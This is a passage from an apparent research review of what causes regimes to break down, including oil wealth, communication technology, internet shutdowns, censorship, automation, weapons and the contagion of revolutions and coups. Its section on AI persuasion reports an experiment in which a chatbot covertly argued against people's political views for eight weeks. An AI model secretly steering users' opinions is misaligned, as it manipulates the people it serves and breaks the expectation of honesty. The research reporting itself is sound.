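Other changes fit the theory that oil money had kept these governments in power. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years. Protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive, while repression stayed level for about a decade and then declined. But the former boom countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

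Political upheaval can also cause oil production to peak. In 1978, strikes in Iran's oilfields cut production and helped bring down the shah. A study that lines up countries by when their production peaked may therefore count some upheavals as results of a decline they helped to cause. The flat trend before the peak makes this less likely as a general explanation but does not rule it out.

A government also has years to adjust when an oilfield slowly declines, but not when prices collapse. Venezuela had funded much of its democracy with oil revenue, as Smith and Waldner note. After prices fell in the 1980s, the government cut spending. Soldiers attempted two coups in 1992, and in 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, who had led the first attempt. When oil income collapsed again after 2014, Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, became more repressive and held on to power for another decade.

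## Studies of the spread of radio, mobile phones and social media

New communication technology can help a government's opponents organize, and it can help the government watch them or win people over. Radio, phones and the internet reached some places years before others, so economists can measure some of the political effects by comparing these places. Almost all of these studies measure votes, protests or trust, which can change without a regime falling.

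### Comparing places that got the technology early and late

Suppose mobile internet reaches region A in 2010 and region B in 2014. Between 2009 and 2011, the share of people who trust the government falls from 52% to 48% in A and from 52% to 51% in B. Trust would probably have fallen by 1 point in A anyway, as it did in B, so the estimated effect of mobile internet is the other 3-point fall.

Estimates of how mobile phones affect politics are wrong if phone companies build first in fast-growing cities where political opinion is already changing. Researchers therefore use instruments for the date a technology arrives, much as the weather studies use rain as an instrument for income. These instruments include hills, which weaken radio signals, lightning, which damages phone masts, and a social network's early spread among people who know its founder.

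### Radio in Germany

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared German districts by the strength of their radio signal, which depends on terrain and the position of transmitters. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news favourable to itself, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive it. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis used radio in their campaign for the 5 March election. Within those five weeks the effect reversed, and the party gained more in places with good reception.

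The technology and the audience were the same in both periods, so the reversal is good evidence that radio's political effect depends on who controls it. The effect also depends on the listeners. Antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had a long history, a pattern like that of the 1931 bank failure, but backfired where it had been rare.

The Weimar Republic's radio broadcasts worked against the Nazis, so radio did not bring Hitler to power. It probably mattered more after he took power, when it helped the Nazis recruit party members and consolidate their rule.

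### Mobile phones in Africa

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied the spread of basic mobile phones, used mainly for calls and texts, across Africa from 1998 to 2012. They compared small areas within each country and used lightning as an instrument for coverage, because networks grew more slowly where it struck often. According to their own summary, published by Microeconomic Insights under the same title, a drop of about four percentage points in economic growth increased protests per person by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on which record of protests they used.

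When the economy was growing well, phones had no effect on protest. Phones therefore seem to magnify the political effect of a recession without creating unrest by themselves. Lightning did not predict protests before phones arrived, which supports the assumption that it affected protest only through phone coverage. Survey data suggest that about half of phones' effect on protest came from better information and half from easier coordination. The effect was especially strong in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

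### A Russian social network

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines VK, Russia's most popular social network, and the protests against electoral fraud on 10 and 11 December 2011. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, just after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and personally approved the first accounts. Most early users were fellow students, who then drew in friends and relatives in their home towns. The study compares 625 cities by the number of students each sent to the university in Durov's five-year cohort, controlling for the numbers sent in the cohorts before and after. Cities that happened to send more students in Durov's cohort should have got VK sooner but otherwise have been similar to other cities.

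The original estimates were that a 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) reported that the original analysis had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. These errors distorted two control variables, each city's distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the instrument's F-statistic fell from 11 to 0.7, so the number of classmates no longer clearly predicted the number of VK users.

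They blame the 0.98 correlation between the two distances, which they argue makes a model containing both perform poorly. When they use driving distances instead, the F-statistic rises to 14 and the estimate is about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 11, compared with a normal rate of 13%. (The 2020 paper mentions protests in 133 cities, but that rate implies about 84.) Without the instrument, the estimate is half a percentage point.

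This explanation is not fully convincing. In the corrected model, distance from Moscow and distance from Saint Petersburg each clearly predict the number of VK users, which would be unlikely if their effects could not be separated. For a given distance from Moscow, cities nearer to Saint Petersburg had more users, and the number of classmates may partly have reflected this nearness. Cities that sent more students in Durov's cohort were still more likely to have protests after the correction, but it is less certain that VK was the reason.

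If VK did increase protest, it probably did so by helping people coordinate. It did not turn people against the government, whose vote share was, if anything, higher where VK had more users. Protests were smaller in cities where users were split between VK and Facebook, although news of the fraud circulated on both. This fits Kuran's theory, in which people who already oppose the government wait for others to act. The protests did not bring down the regime, and Putin won the presidency again three months later. *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a later summary by Enikolopov and his coauthors, notes that the protests surprised the government and warns that a government expecting protests could censor or manipulate what people see.

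### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020), the largest of these studies, combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of 3G coverage. 3G was the first mobile technology that made it easy to browse the web and watch videos on a phone. In the average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade, which lowered the share with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. If the effect is proportional, giving everyone access would lower the share by about 6 points. Confidence did not fall before 3G arrived, and an analysis using lightning as an instrument for 3G coverage confirmed the result.

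Confidence in the government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government controlled the traditional media. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, approval of the government rose. People seem to have changed their opinions after learning how corrupt their governments were, although Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories contributed. Basic phones did not lower approval. This is compatible with the African results, because a small minority can organize more protests even if most people's opinions stay the same.

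In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G mobile internet reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Among opposition parties, only populist parties gained, on both the left and the right.

### From protests and votes to regime change

Comparing regions cannot show whether a technology brings down a national government. If mobile internet in region A leads to a revolution, region B gets the new regime too, so the two regions do not differ. Comparing countries avoids this problem but leaves few cases. Suppose half of the 1,160 country-years in a study like Guriev's had wide 3G coverage, and that coverage raised the yearly risk of regime breakdown from 2% to 3%. There would be about 17 breakdowns with coverage and 12 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

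| Study | Outcome measured | Size of effect | What happened to the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adena and colleagues | Nazi vote | Slower gains under the republic, faster under Hitler | Broke down through Hitler's appointment and later seizure of power |
| Manacorda and Tesei | Protests per person | 8% to 23% larger increase in a downturn | Not studied |
| Enikolopov and colleagues | Chance of a protest in a city | About +4 points for 10% more users | Survived |
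| Guriev and colleagues | Confidence in government | −2.5 points | Not studied |
| Guriev and colleagues | Vote for governing parties in Europe | −4.7 points | Not studied |

A rough calculation suggests that extra protest may add little to the total risk of regime breakdown. Popular revolts account for about 5% of regime breakdowns since the French Revolution, so in a regime with a yearly hazard of 5%, they would contribute about 0.25 percentage points. If phones increased revolts by 23%, the upper figure for protests in an African downturn, the total hazard would rise only to 5.06%. This assumes that revolts increase in proportion to protests, though threshold models allow much larger jumps, and it leaves out any coups that protest encourages.

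A study of Malaysia comes closest to linking these technologies to a change of power. Guriev and colleagues cite it as evidence that fast internet helped end the ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. But the coalition lost only its two-thirds majority in 2008 and governed for another ten years. It left office after losing an election, without a regime breakdown.

### Internet shutdowns

Governments that fear online coordination can cut off the network. Egypt's government shut down the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown made the unrest worse. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by CBS News, he argued that it affected people who had taken no interest in politics, and that many went into the streets to find out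 what was happening. He added that it led protesters to organize locally, and that the police found many scattered gatherings harder to control than one large one.

A hypothetical city of 100 people shows why shutting down phone networks can either reduce or increase protest. The city has two districts of 50 people each, A and B, and most people will join a protest once 20% of the people they can observe are protesting. They can observe the whole city when phones work, but only their own district during a shutdown. All the committed protesters live in district A.

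| Committed protesters | Final number with phones | Final number without phones |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 50 |
| 25 | 100 | 50 |

In the first row, phones show everyone that only 15% of the city is protesting, so nobody else joins. Without phones, people in district A see 30% of their neighbours protesting, and the whole district joins. In the second row, the movement is already large enough to spread across the city, but the shutdown confines it to one district.

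Hassanpour's evidence comes from a single shutdown, and its date makes its effect hard to isolate. 28 January was a Friday, and organizers had already called for large protests after midday prayers, so the crowds would probably have grown without the shutdown. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later, after the army withdrew its support.

Iran cut off most internet access for about a week in November 2019 while its security forces killed hundreds of protesters, and the regime survived. In Nepal, by contrast, a ban on social media in September 2025 helped set off youth-led protests that forced out the prime minister within days. Counting such cases would not show whether shutdowns help or hurt governments, because governments tend to order them when they are already in danger.

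### Censorship and facial recognition

Censorship can be much narrower than a shutdown. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts posted messages on many Chinese social media sites and recorded which messages censors removed. Censors were much more likely to remove posts about protests and other collective action than posts that only criticized officials. This pattern is consistent with a government that fears coordination more than bad publicity, and the evidence from VK suggests that this fear is reasonable.

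Cameras let the state identify protesters who get past the censors. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and his coauthors matched reports of unrest across China with nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they used the fact that people protest more in good weather. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

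Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not random, so the places that bought more may also have become more repressive in other ways, or better at keeping protests out of the news. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that AI can help an autocracy prevent protest. It does not give a relative risk for regime breakdown, because China had the same regime throughout.

### Persuasion by AI

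Radio carries the same message to every listener, whereas a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI can therefore change people's behavior as well as their survey answers.

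AI seems much less persuasive when it hides its purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

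By these figures, secretly biasing an assistant that everyone uses would shift public opinion by about 1 point, roughly as much as open conversations with 5% of the public (5% of 21 points). That could decide a close election but would rarely endanger a regime. Open persuasion has a larger effect on each person, but people have to agree to the conversation, and in a free country the other side can use AI too. Germany's experience in 1933 suggests that the danger is greater when one party controls the medium and its opponents cannot reply. Neither result covers that situation.

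Public opinion also has only an indirect effect on the officers, foreign armies and incumbents who end most regimes. AI that helped plotters or protesters coordinate might threaten a government more than AI that argued with voters, but neither experiment tested this.

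## Historical and local studies of labour-saving machines and new weapons

New technology can also unsettle a country by changing how people earn a living or how armies fight. There is little direct evidence that either change brings regimes down. The best studies of machines measure riots and votes, and the main study of weapons measures moves towards democracy, so none gives a relative risk for regime breakdown.

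### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, once provided up to half of English farm labourers' winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it spread slowly until about 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable. With a horse-driven machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much. The Swing riots began among labourers in Kent in August 1830 and reached 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking, looting and attacks on the authorities. They were named after "Captain Swing", the mythical leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

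Caprettini and Voth (*Rage against the Machines*, 2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the Swing riots in England. They located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements of farms that came with one and for manufacturers' lists of customers. They also included machines mentioned in the Board of Agriculture's surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of parishes without one, a relative risk of 1.9.

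That figure may be too low. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared unrest, and the newspapers did not mention most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in a newspaper advertisement for one.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument for the number of threshing machines. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing with the early machines, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, which was hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil did not predict unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption that it affected the riots only through the machines. But the poor harvests just before the riots may have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others, in which case soil would also have affected unrest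 through the harvests.

In a simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.4 extra riots. With soil as the instrument, the estimate is about 6.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 10. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so 6.5 riots per machine would account for 0.40 riots per parish, more than happened. The low end of the interval would still account for about 60% of the riots. Newspapers probably missed several machines for each one they recorded. If they recorded only 11%, each machine caused about 0.7 riots.

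The machines had been spreading quickly for 20 years before the riots, so something else must explain the timing. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium all contributed. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where labourers had fewer other jobs. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Both comparisons are simple correlations, because soil predicted the presence of machines too weakly within each half of the sample to estimate a causal effect.

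### From the riots to the Reform Act

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The state executed 19 people, sent 481 to penal colonies and imprisoned more than 700, according to the encyclopedia entry *Swing riots*. A government led by the Whigs, the parliamentary faction that favoured limited reform, replaced the Tories in November 1830. According to the University of Warwick's *Captain Swing*, the new government treated the rioters more harshly than the Tories had, while promising to reform Parliament. The new prime minister, Charles Grey, told the House of Lords that the aim of reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

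This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which an elite shares power to escape a temporary threat. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory using the election of spring 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. They counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each extra riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.8). The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots, so the riots were probably not just concentrated in places that already favoured reform.

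Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the Whigs' 13.7-point gain. But the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points per riot, that accounts for only 4.5 points, about a third of the gain. Their matching and instrumental-variable estimates are two to five times as large and could explain all of it.

The riots seem to have influenced voters more than members of Parliament. In March 1831, before the election, the reform bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that members from areas with rural riots were no more likely to support it. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Self-interest also mattered, since members were more likely to vote for the bill if their county stood to gain seats.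 Because the bill passed by one vote, any of these influences could have been decisive. It became law only in June 1832, after further unrest in the industrial towns and the king's promise to appoint enough new lords to pass it.

There is good evidence that machines caused riots and that riots helped the Whigs. The claim that machines helped bring about the Reform Act is an inference from these two findings, and the size of the machines' contribution is very uncertain. Recorded machines account for about 7% of the riots in the simple comparison and all of them in the soil estimate. If riots produced a third of the Whigs' gain in 1831, machines produced between about 2% and 33% of it.

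The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm labourers still had no vote. The monarchy and Parliament survived, and the government wrote the new rules, so Britain in 1832 is an example of reform guided by the incumbents. The labourers may instead have won a delay in the spread of new technology. The 2017 draft of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots, but the published article leaves this finding out.

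### Industrial robots and voting

Studies of modern automation look at its effect on elections. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in American labour markets that were more exposed to industrial robots. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect from robots could have decided the result, as could many other small influences.

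*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 and found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. Exposure is hard to measure because a man who lost a job in a car factory to a robot may now drive a van, and his current job would make him look unexposed. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (2019), therefore estimated exposure using the jobs that existed in each person's region before the study began. It also used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument. It found that exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

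Such discontent does not necessarily lead to organized protest. In later work on 15 western European countries, Anelli and coauthors found that robots reduced union membership between 2002 and 2018, mainly because jobs moved from unionized industries to others. Weaker unions may make it harder for workers to coordinate strikes or demonstrations.

### Decades instead of months

Industrialization took far longer than the shocks in most studies of war and economic crisis.

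| Change | How fast it happened | When the political effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Currency crash | Within 12 months | Mostly within six months |
| Defeat in war | Usually months or years | Mostly within a year |
| Recession | Usually one or two years | Most studies test the next year or two |
| Threshing machines | Over 40 years, faster after 1810 | Riots after 20 years of faster adoption |
| Industrial robots in western Europe | Over decades | Votes studied over 16 years |

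A worker whose income halves over 20 years loses about 3.4% a year. A model that tests for regime breakdown one year after a bad year would probably miss the effect of such a slow decline. It might even get the direction of the effect wrong, because labour-saving machines raise output. Industrialization therefore appears in national accounts as a run of good years, and these models treat growth as protective. Caprettini and Voth point out that the threshing machine raised landowners' profits while reducing labour's share of income.

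A single machine could suddenly take over most of a village's winter threshing. But only 14% of parishes had a riot, which probably made it easier for the government to send soldiers where it needed them. Caprettini and Voth argue that later waves of automation caused less unrest because they were more gradual, affected a smaller part of the workforce and often created skilled jobs. The threshing machine, by contrast, replaced men with horses, women and boys.

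National histories do not settle whether industrialization destabilizes governments. Britain industrialized first and kept its monarchy and Parliament, while Russia industrialized rapidly from the 1890s and had revolutions in 1905 and 1917. But both revolutions began during wars that were going badly for Russia. Defeat alone can endanger a government, so the revolutions cannot show how much industrialization contributed to them.

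### What rulers need from their people

New weapons can affect a regime by changing how many soldiers a ruler needs and how likely a revolt is to succeed. In an invented example, a ruler would lose 30 units by granting people the vote. With muskets, the ruler needs a huge army and would lose 50 units by forcing people to serve in it, so the ruler does better by granting the vote in return for willing service. With tanks and aircraft, a smaller army is enough and the ruler would lose only 10 units by forcing people to serve, so there is no military reason to share power.

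The ruler may still fear a revolt. Suppose citizens would gain 40 from a successful revolt and lose 20 from a failed one, so they revolt only if their chance of success is above 20/60, or 33%. Against soldiers with muskets, their chance is 40%. Rulers who would lose 100 if the revolt succeeded face an expected loss of 40, so they are better off conceding the vote, which would lose them 30. Combat helicopters cut the citizens' chance of success to 10%, so nobody revolts and the ruler concedes nothing.

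Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, provide evidence for the first step of the argument about soldiers, using data on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. In the 19th century, railways made it possible to move and supply mass armies, and armies grew much larger. In the late 20th century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. The French Revolution made little difference to levels of mobilization, although it is often credited with creating the mass army. The study explains the size of armies but not the survival of regimes, so the link to political rights remains a theory at this point.

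Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender tested that link directly in *Jumping the Gun* (2023). They recorded when each independent state acquired 29 types of weapon, from small arms to combat helicopters, between 1820 and 2010. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023) reports that autocracies with the most advanced weapons are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to democratize in a given year than those with the least advanced. Hariri and Wingender's *The Perils of Modern Arms* reports that, after allowing for income, autocracies with better weapons than the median are half as likely to democratize as the rest. If the yearly chance were 2.6% for a poorly armed autocracy and 1.3% for a well-armed one, their chances of democratizing within 20 years would be 41% and 23%.

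Hariri and Wingender also found evidence for both parts of the theory. Resistance to a regime made democratization more likely only in countries whose weapons were not ahead of their economic development. In a second study, covering 1850 to 2010, countries whose weapons were ahead had less democracy, more violent repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. They argue that Western Europe democratized partly because its weapons and its economy advanced together. Elsewhere, rulers could import modern arms long before a large middle class existed to demand a say in government.

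Rulers who expect trouble may buy more weapons, so Hariri and Wingender used other countries' weapons as an instrument, giving nearby countries more weight. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. The main results held when they gave recent weapons more weight or left out any one country, decade or region. They were less sure that the instrument was valid, because it should have been unrelated to income, trade and war but was related to all three in their test. However, the test shuffled the finished instrument among countries at random, which ignores the similarity of neighbours and so can make a chance relationship look real. Even so, neighbours influence each other's politics as well as their arsenals, so the estimated effect may not be entirely due to weapons.

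The result also applies only to democratization. Better weapons may not prevent one autocracy from replacing another, since the officers who control the weapons can use them in a coup. According to a summary by Hachette Speakers Bureau, the political scientist Adam Casey found in *Up in Arms* that American-backed dictators during the Cold War lasted no longer than those without outside help, and that the aid often destabilized them.

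### Sudden changes in warfare

Japan is perhaps the clearest case of a regime that fell soon after meeting superior weapons. American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced the shogun's government to open the country's ports. In 1868 domains that had bought modern rifles from abroad overthrew the shogunate. But China's Qing dynasty, which British steamships helped to defeat in 1842, lasted until 1912. Both countries faced foreign demands and lost prestige at the same time as they met the new weapons, so the separate effect of the weapons is hard to judge.

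Some new weapons may favour rebels. Hariri and Wingender quote George Orwell's view that expensive weapons tend to produce despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. In *The democratisation of asymmetry*, Burilkov describes how precision-guided missiles, once limited to powerful militaries, have reached groups such as Yemen's Houthis. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 used attack drones, though his army was already demoralized and his foreign allies were busy elsewhere. Hariri and Wingender's original data end in 2010, too early to include such cases. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) extends the record to 2023 and 31 technologies, but it tracks adoption by states, so it cannot by itself show what happens when rebels get the same weapons.

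## Tests for contagion in waves of revolutions and coups

Regimes often break down in several countries at about the same time. One possible reason is contagion, in which a revolution or coup in one country sets off others. Another is that all the countries suffered the same shock. The difference matters for estimating risk, because a shock that hits only a few countries is much more dangerous to the rest if breakdown spreads.

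### How a change-point model finds clusters

Djuve and colleagues used a change-point model to identify the two long periods of frequent breakdown, 1798 to 1881 and 1913 to 1995. Such a model assumes that the yearly rate of breakdown varies around a fixed average until it jumps to a new one at an unknown date.

Suppose that in eight successive years 2%, 3%, 2%, 3%, 7%, 8%, 6% and 7% of regimes break down. A single average of 4.75% fits badly, and the squared differences from it add up to 43.5. With one average for the first four years (2.5%) and another for the last four (7%), the total is only 3. Putting the break a year earlier raises the total to 15.5, so the rate most likely jumped after the fourth year. Adding more breaks nearly always reduces the total further, so researchers also have to judge how many are justified. Djuve and colleagues tried two, three, four and five breaks, and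 four fitted best.

The model dates the changes but does not explain them, and it would show a gradual rise as a sudden step. It also identifies long eras rather than brief waves, so 1848 is just one year in the first era. Coups were most common in the 1960s and 1970s, uprisings around 1848 and in the 1920s, and liberalization guided by incumbents around the end of the Cold War. Because these peaks came at different times, a single cause is unlikely to explain all three kinds of breakdown.

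### Three explanations that look alike

Revolutions and coups may come in waves because people copy a success abroad, which political scientists call diffusion. Several countries may also suffer the same shock, such as a drought. A great power may also stop protecting its allies or start imposing its own system on other countries.

Researchers can easily mistake a common shock for diffusion. Suppose that droughts strike two neighbouring countries together in half of all years. Each regime has a 20% chance of breaking down in a drought year and a 4% chance in other years, and neither country copies the other. If one regime falls, it was probably a drought year, so the other regime's chance of falling that year is about 17%, compared with about 11% if the first survives. A researcher without data on droughts would conclude that a breakdown next door raises the risk by about half.

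### Economic shocks and democratic neighbours

Houle, Kayser and Xiang's *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (2014) uses data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004 to try to separate diffusion from common shocks. The figures here come from this draft, which was published in 2016 as *Diffusion or Confusion*.

Houle and colleagues first showed that neighbouring countries suffer economic shocks together. Only 8% of autocracies were in a growth crisis when none of their neighbours was, compared with 68% when all of them were. They also criticized earlier studies for counting all of a country's democratic neighbours, however long ago those neighbours had democratized. By that measure, Mexico's democratization in 2000 counts as evidence of diffusion from the United States. When Houle and colleagues counted only neighbours that had democratized in the past one to three years, the effect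 on democratization was weak and soon faded.

They then split each transition into two steps. First, an autocracy breaks down, which happened in 7.8% of country-years. Then either a democracy or another autocracy replaces it. About a quarter of fallen autocracies became democracies. Slow growth made breakdown more likely, while democratic neighbours had no clear effect on it. Neighbours did affect what replaced a fallen autocracy. If half of a country's neighbours had democratized in the past year, a fallen autocracy had about a 50% chance of becoming a democracy.

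This could explain why *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (Gleditsch and Ward, 2006) found stronger signs of diffusion. If neighbours double the chance that a fallen autocracy becomes a democracy, the number of democratic transitions doubles even if no more regimes fall.

The evidence against contagion in the first step is less conclusive than it seems. By a rough calculation from the draft's results, if half of a country's neighbours had just democratized, its yearly risk of breakdown could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. A severe economic contraction is associated with a rise in that risk from 7.8% to about 10%, so the data cannot rule out contagion of about the same strength. That rise is also too small to turn a quiet period into a wave. The estimated effect of growth is about 17 times as large when rainfall is used as an instrument, so the case for economic shocks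 as the main cause of waves depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate.

The test may also miss some diffusion because it counts only neighbours that became democracies. It would not count a revolution that produced another autocracy, as in Iran in 1979, as an example to copy. Goldring and Greitens (2019) argue in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion* that breakdown often spreads among similar dictatorships instead of among neighbours. But similar dictatorships may depend on the same export or the same foreign protector, so they too can fall together without copying one another.

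### Great powers and the revolutions of 1989

Gunitsky (2014) argues in *From Shocks to Waves* that sudden shifts in power among the leading states shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. A fast-rising power can impose its system on other states by force, win them over with trade and aid, or inspire them to imitate it.

The supplementary *Robustness Checks* use about 7,000 country-years from 1900 to 2000, but the main measure, the yearly change in America's share of power among the leading states, is the same for every country in a given year. It therefore has only about 100 separate values, which provide less evidence than the sample size suggests, and a handful of events, such as the two world wars, probably account for most of the large changes. In many of these models, transitions in neighbouring countries also predict democracy, so evidence that great-power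 shifts matter does not rule out diffusion.

Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) point out in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* that a shift in power can also result from domestic reform, as it partly did in the Soviet Union. They add that such shifts are easy to recognize only in retrospect, which makes the theory hard to use for forecasting.

The theory fits 1989 well. Under the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet Union used force to keep communist governments in power in allied countries. Mikhail Gorbachev had abandoned the doctrine by 1988, and within two years communist rule had collapsed across Eastern Europe. Houle and colleagues cite a study of 43 liberalizations in which diffusion played a key role in only seven. Six of the seven were in countries that had been under Soviet influence, and Houle and colleagues argue that the end of the doctrine, rather than diffusion, triggered those six.

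Copying probably still affected the timing. The Soviet threat had receded well before the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, but mass protests in Prague did not begin until eight days after the opening. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018) allows for waves that combine a great power's influence with copying. It classifies 13 waves by whether the outside influence came from a great power or from across a border, and by whether it was strong enough to override domestic events in determining the timing.

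### Why fast waves often fail

The best evidence for copying comes from 1848. King Louis Philippe of France fell on 24 February. Weyland's *Making Waves* dates the first protests to 27 February in Baden, 3 March in Stuttgart, 6 March in Munich, 13 March in Vienna and 18 March in Berlin. Bad harvests and a recession had hurt much of Europe in the preceding years, but they cannot explain why protest spread almost as fast as the news from Paris. France also did not send armies to spread its revolution, though it had in the 1790s.

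Weyland argues that people gave too much weight to a single dramatic event, the French success, and exaggerated how closely their own country resembled France. Suppose a revolt would succeed in only one of ten countries, and people will join one if they think its chance is better than one in three. News of a distant victory should raise their estimate only slightly, perhaps from 10% to 15%. If it rises to 50% instead, people revolt in all ten countries and fail in nine. In 1848 most rulers east of France still controlled their armies, and they used them after the initial surprise.

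Weyland argues that later waves spread more slowly because parties and trade unions had formed, and their leaders were better informed and held followers back until the chances of success improved. The table gives his figures for the average delay after the triggering event and the average change in Polity score.

| Wave | Average delay | Average change in Polity score |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1830–31 | 0.4 years | +0.4 |
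| Europe, 1847–50 | 0.1 years | About +1 |
| Europe, 1916–19 | 1.3 years | +4 |
| South America, 1974–90 | 5 years | +11 |

The slower waves brought more democracy overall, but the wave of 1830 was slower and less successful than that of 1848. The pattern therefore depends on the contrast between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which differed in many ways besides party organization. For example, Germany and Austria democratized in 1918 and 1919 after losing a war. The wave of 1989 was fast and successful, as Weyland acknowledges, probably because the Soviet army no longer backed the governments.

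A fast wave can be very dangerous to existing regimes even if it fails, meaning here that little lasting democracy follows. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, but many of the new ones were short-lived. A provisional government in Modena lasted from March to August, and the Prussian king took back power in a self-coup in December.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 followed a similar course. Tunisia's president fled on 14 January, mass protests began in Egypt 11 days later, and others soon followed across the region. *The Arab Spring* (2012) applies the same explanation as for 1848, arguing that repression had left Arab societies without organized leaders who could judge the chances of success. Record world food prices were a common shock, but they affected food importers everywhere, so copying better explains why protests spread so quickly from Tunisia.

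Rulers also learn from events abroad. Houle and colleagues note that the governments of Libya and Syria turned to harsher repression after seeing what had happened in Tunisia and Egypt. In *Crafting Counterrevolution*, Weyland finds that the reaction against the revolutions of 1848 spread more gradually than the revolutions themselves because rulers planned it more carefully. A successful revolt abroad can thus make revolts more common but each one less likely to succeed.

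### Whether coups spread

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious*, used extreme bounds analysis to test whether coups spread. They ran nearly 1.2 million models with different combinations of reasonable choices, such as which other factors to control for and how long the effect takes, to check whether the result depended on those choices. They found little evidence that coups spread, but found that events involving large crowds do.

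One likely reason is that an officer's chances of a successful coup depend mainly on a few colleagues in the same army, and a foreign coup reveals little about those colleagues. But researchers also disagree about whether protests spread between countries. *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* (Houle and Kayser, 2019) cites work by Brancati and Lucardi that found no support for the spread of pro-democracy protests.

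The question of whether coups spread between countries became prominent after soldiers carried out six successful coups and three failed attempts between February 2021 and February 2022, by the count in Inkstick Media's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022). Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, calls this cluster a coincidence among countries already prone to coups. They were poor and partly democratic, and had recently experienced successful coups. Most of these traits change slowly, so they explain where the coups happened better than when.

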